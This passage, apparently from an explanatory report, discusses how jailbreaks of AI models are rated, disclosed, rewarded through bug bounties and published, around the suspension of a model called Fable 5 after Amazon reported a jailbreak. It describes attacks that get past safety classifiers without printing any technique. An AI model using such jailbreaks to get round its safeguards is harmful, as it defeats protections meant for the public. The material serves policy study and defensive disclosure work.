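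With the framework, both sides would have known what to test in June, but the suspension might still have happened. The framework ranks jailbreaks but doesn't specify which rating justifies withdrawing a model. Officials who already thought Anthropic was not taking the matter seriously would have had little reason to accept a score the company calculated itself, and the Forum's members also develop the models that the framework would rate. Independent scoring would help with both of these last two problems.

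Because the baseline moves, a jailbreak's score falls when another company releases an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, since attackers can then get the same help elsewhere. This is correct as a measure of added risk, but if every developer relied on it, each could cite the others' weak safeguards as a reason not to improve its own. According to Kumari, Microsoft says people should judge an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access to data, and not by the jailbreak technique alone.

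### Who should hear about a jailbreak first

In software security, a researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the manufacturer privately, waits for a fix and then publishes. Amazon's finding reached the White House by phone, and Kahn writes that it is unclear when Amazon first contacted Anthropic. Geomblog's *The "fable" of Anthropic and the USG* (2026) contrasts this with an ongoing process in which independent testers identify risks, tell the companies and make sure they act, which is how cybersecurity already works without government involvement.

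AI Frontiers points out that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, but many outside researchers don't have even Amazon's options. After the suspension, Anthropic opened a HackerOne programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. It also said it was creating a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock and promised to notify the government quickly of significant findings.

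Bug bounties give people a reason to report a jailbreak instead of posting or selling it. They work better with a severity scale, since a company that pays the same for every jailbreak will receive many trivial ones and may be outbid for the dangerous ones. But if a bounty pays only for serious findings, the company decides what is serious. A researcher who disagrees may want to publish, which an overly broad confidentiality agreement would prevent.

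Publishing lets other people check both the researcher's claim and the company's reply. Outsiders could judge the Fable dispute much better once Moussouris had described the report. But attackers can also use a published jailbreak, and it may remain dangerous after the developer responds, because a retrained classifier may still miss variations on it, whereas a software patch normally removes the flaw it targets. The technique may also work on other companies' models, as some attacks in Gray Swan's contest did, so reporting it to one developer can leave the rest exposed.

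Under Anthropic's draft scale, a technique scores zero for discoverability if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, even if it would otherwise be easy to use. That score is reasonable while the technique stays secret, but it has to change once someone else finds the technique. Someone else could have found Amazon's technique quickly, because programmers use similar wording every day. The press published the wording within three days of the directive, more than two weeks before Fable returned with its new classifier. Nobody could use the wording on Fable during that time because the model was offline.

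Some jailbreakers neither publish nor report their techniques. In July 2026, one known as Pliny the Liberator made the unverified claim that he was withholding a universal technique. FAR.AI found no universal technique for Fable 5 that month, but it searched public techniques and could easily have missed a private one. Pliny could support his claim without publishing the technique by letting a trusted tester try it on new requests of the tester's choice and report only the success rate. Withholding the technique from the public makes it harder for attackers to copy, but if he also withholds it from the developers, they can't fix the weakness before someone else discovers it.
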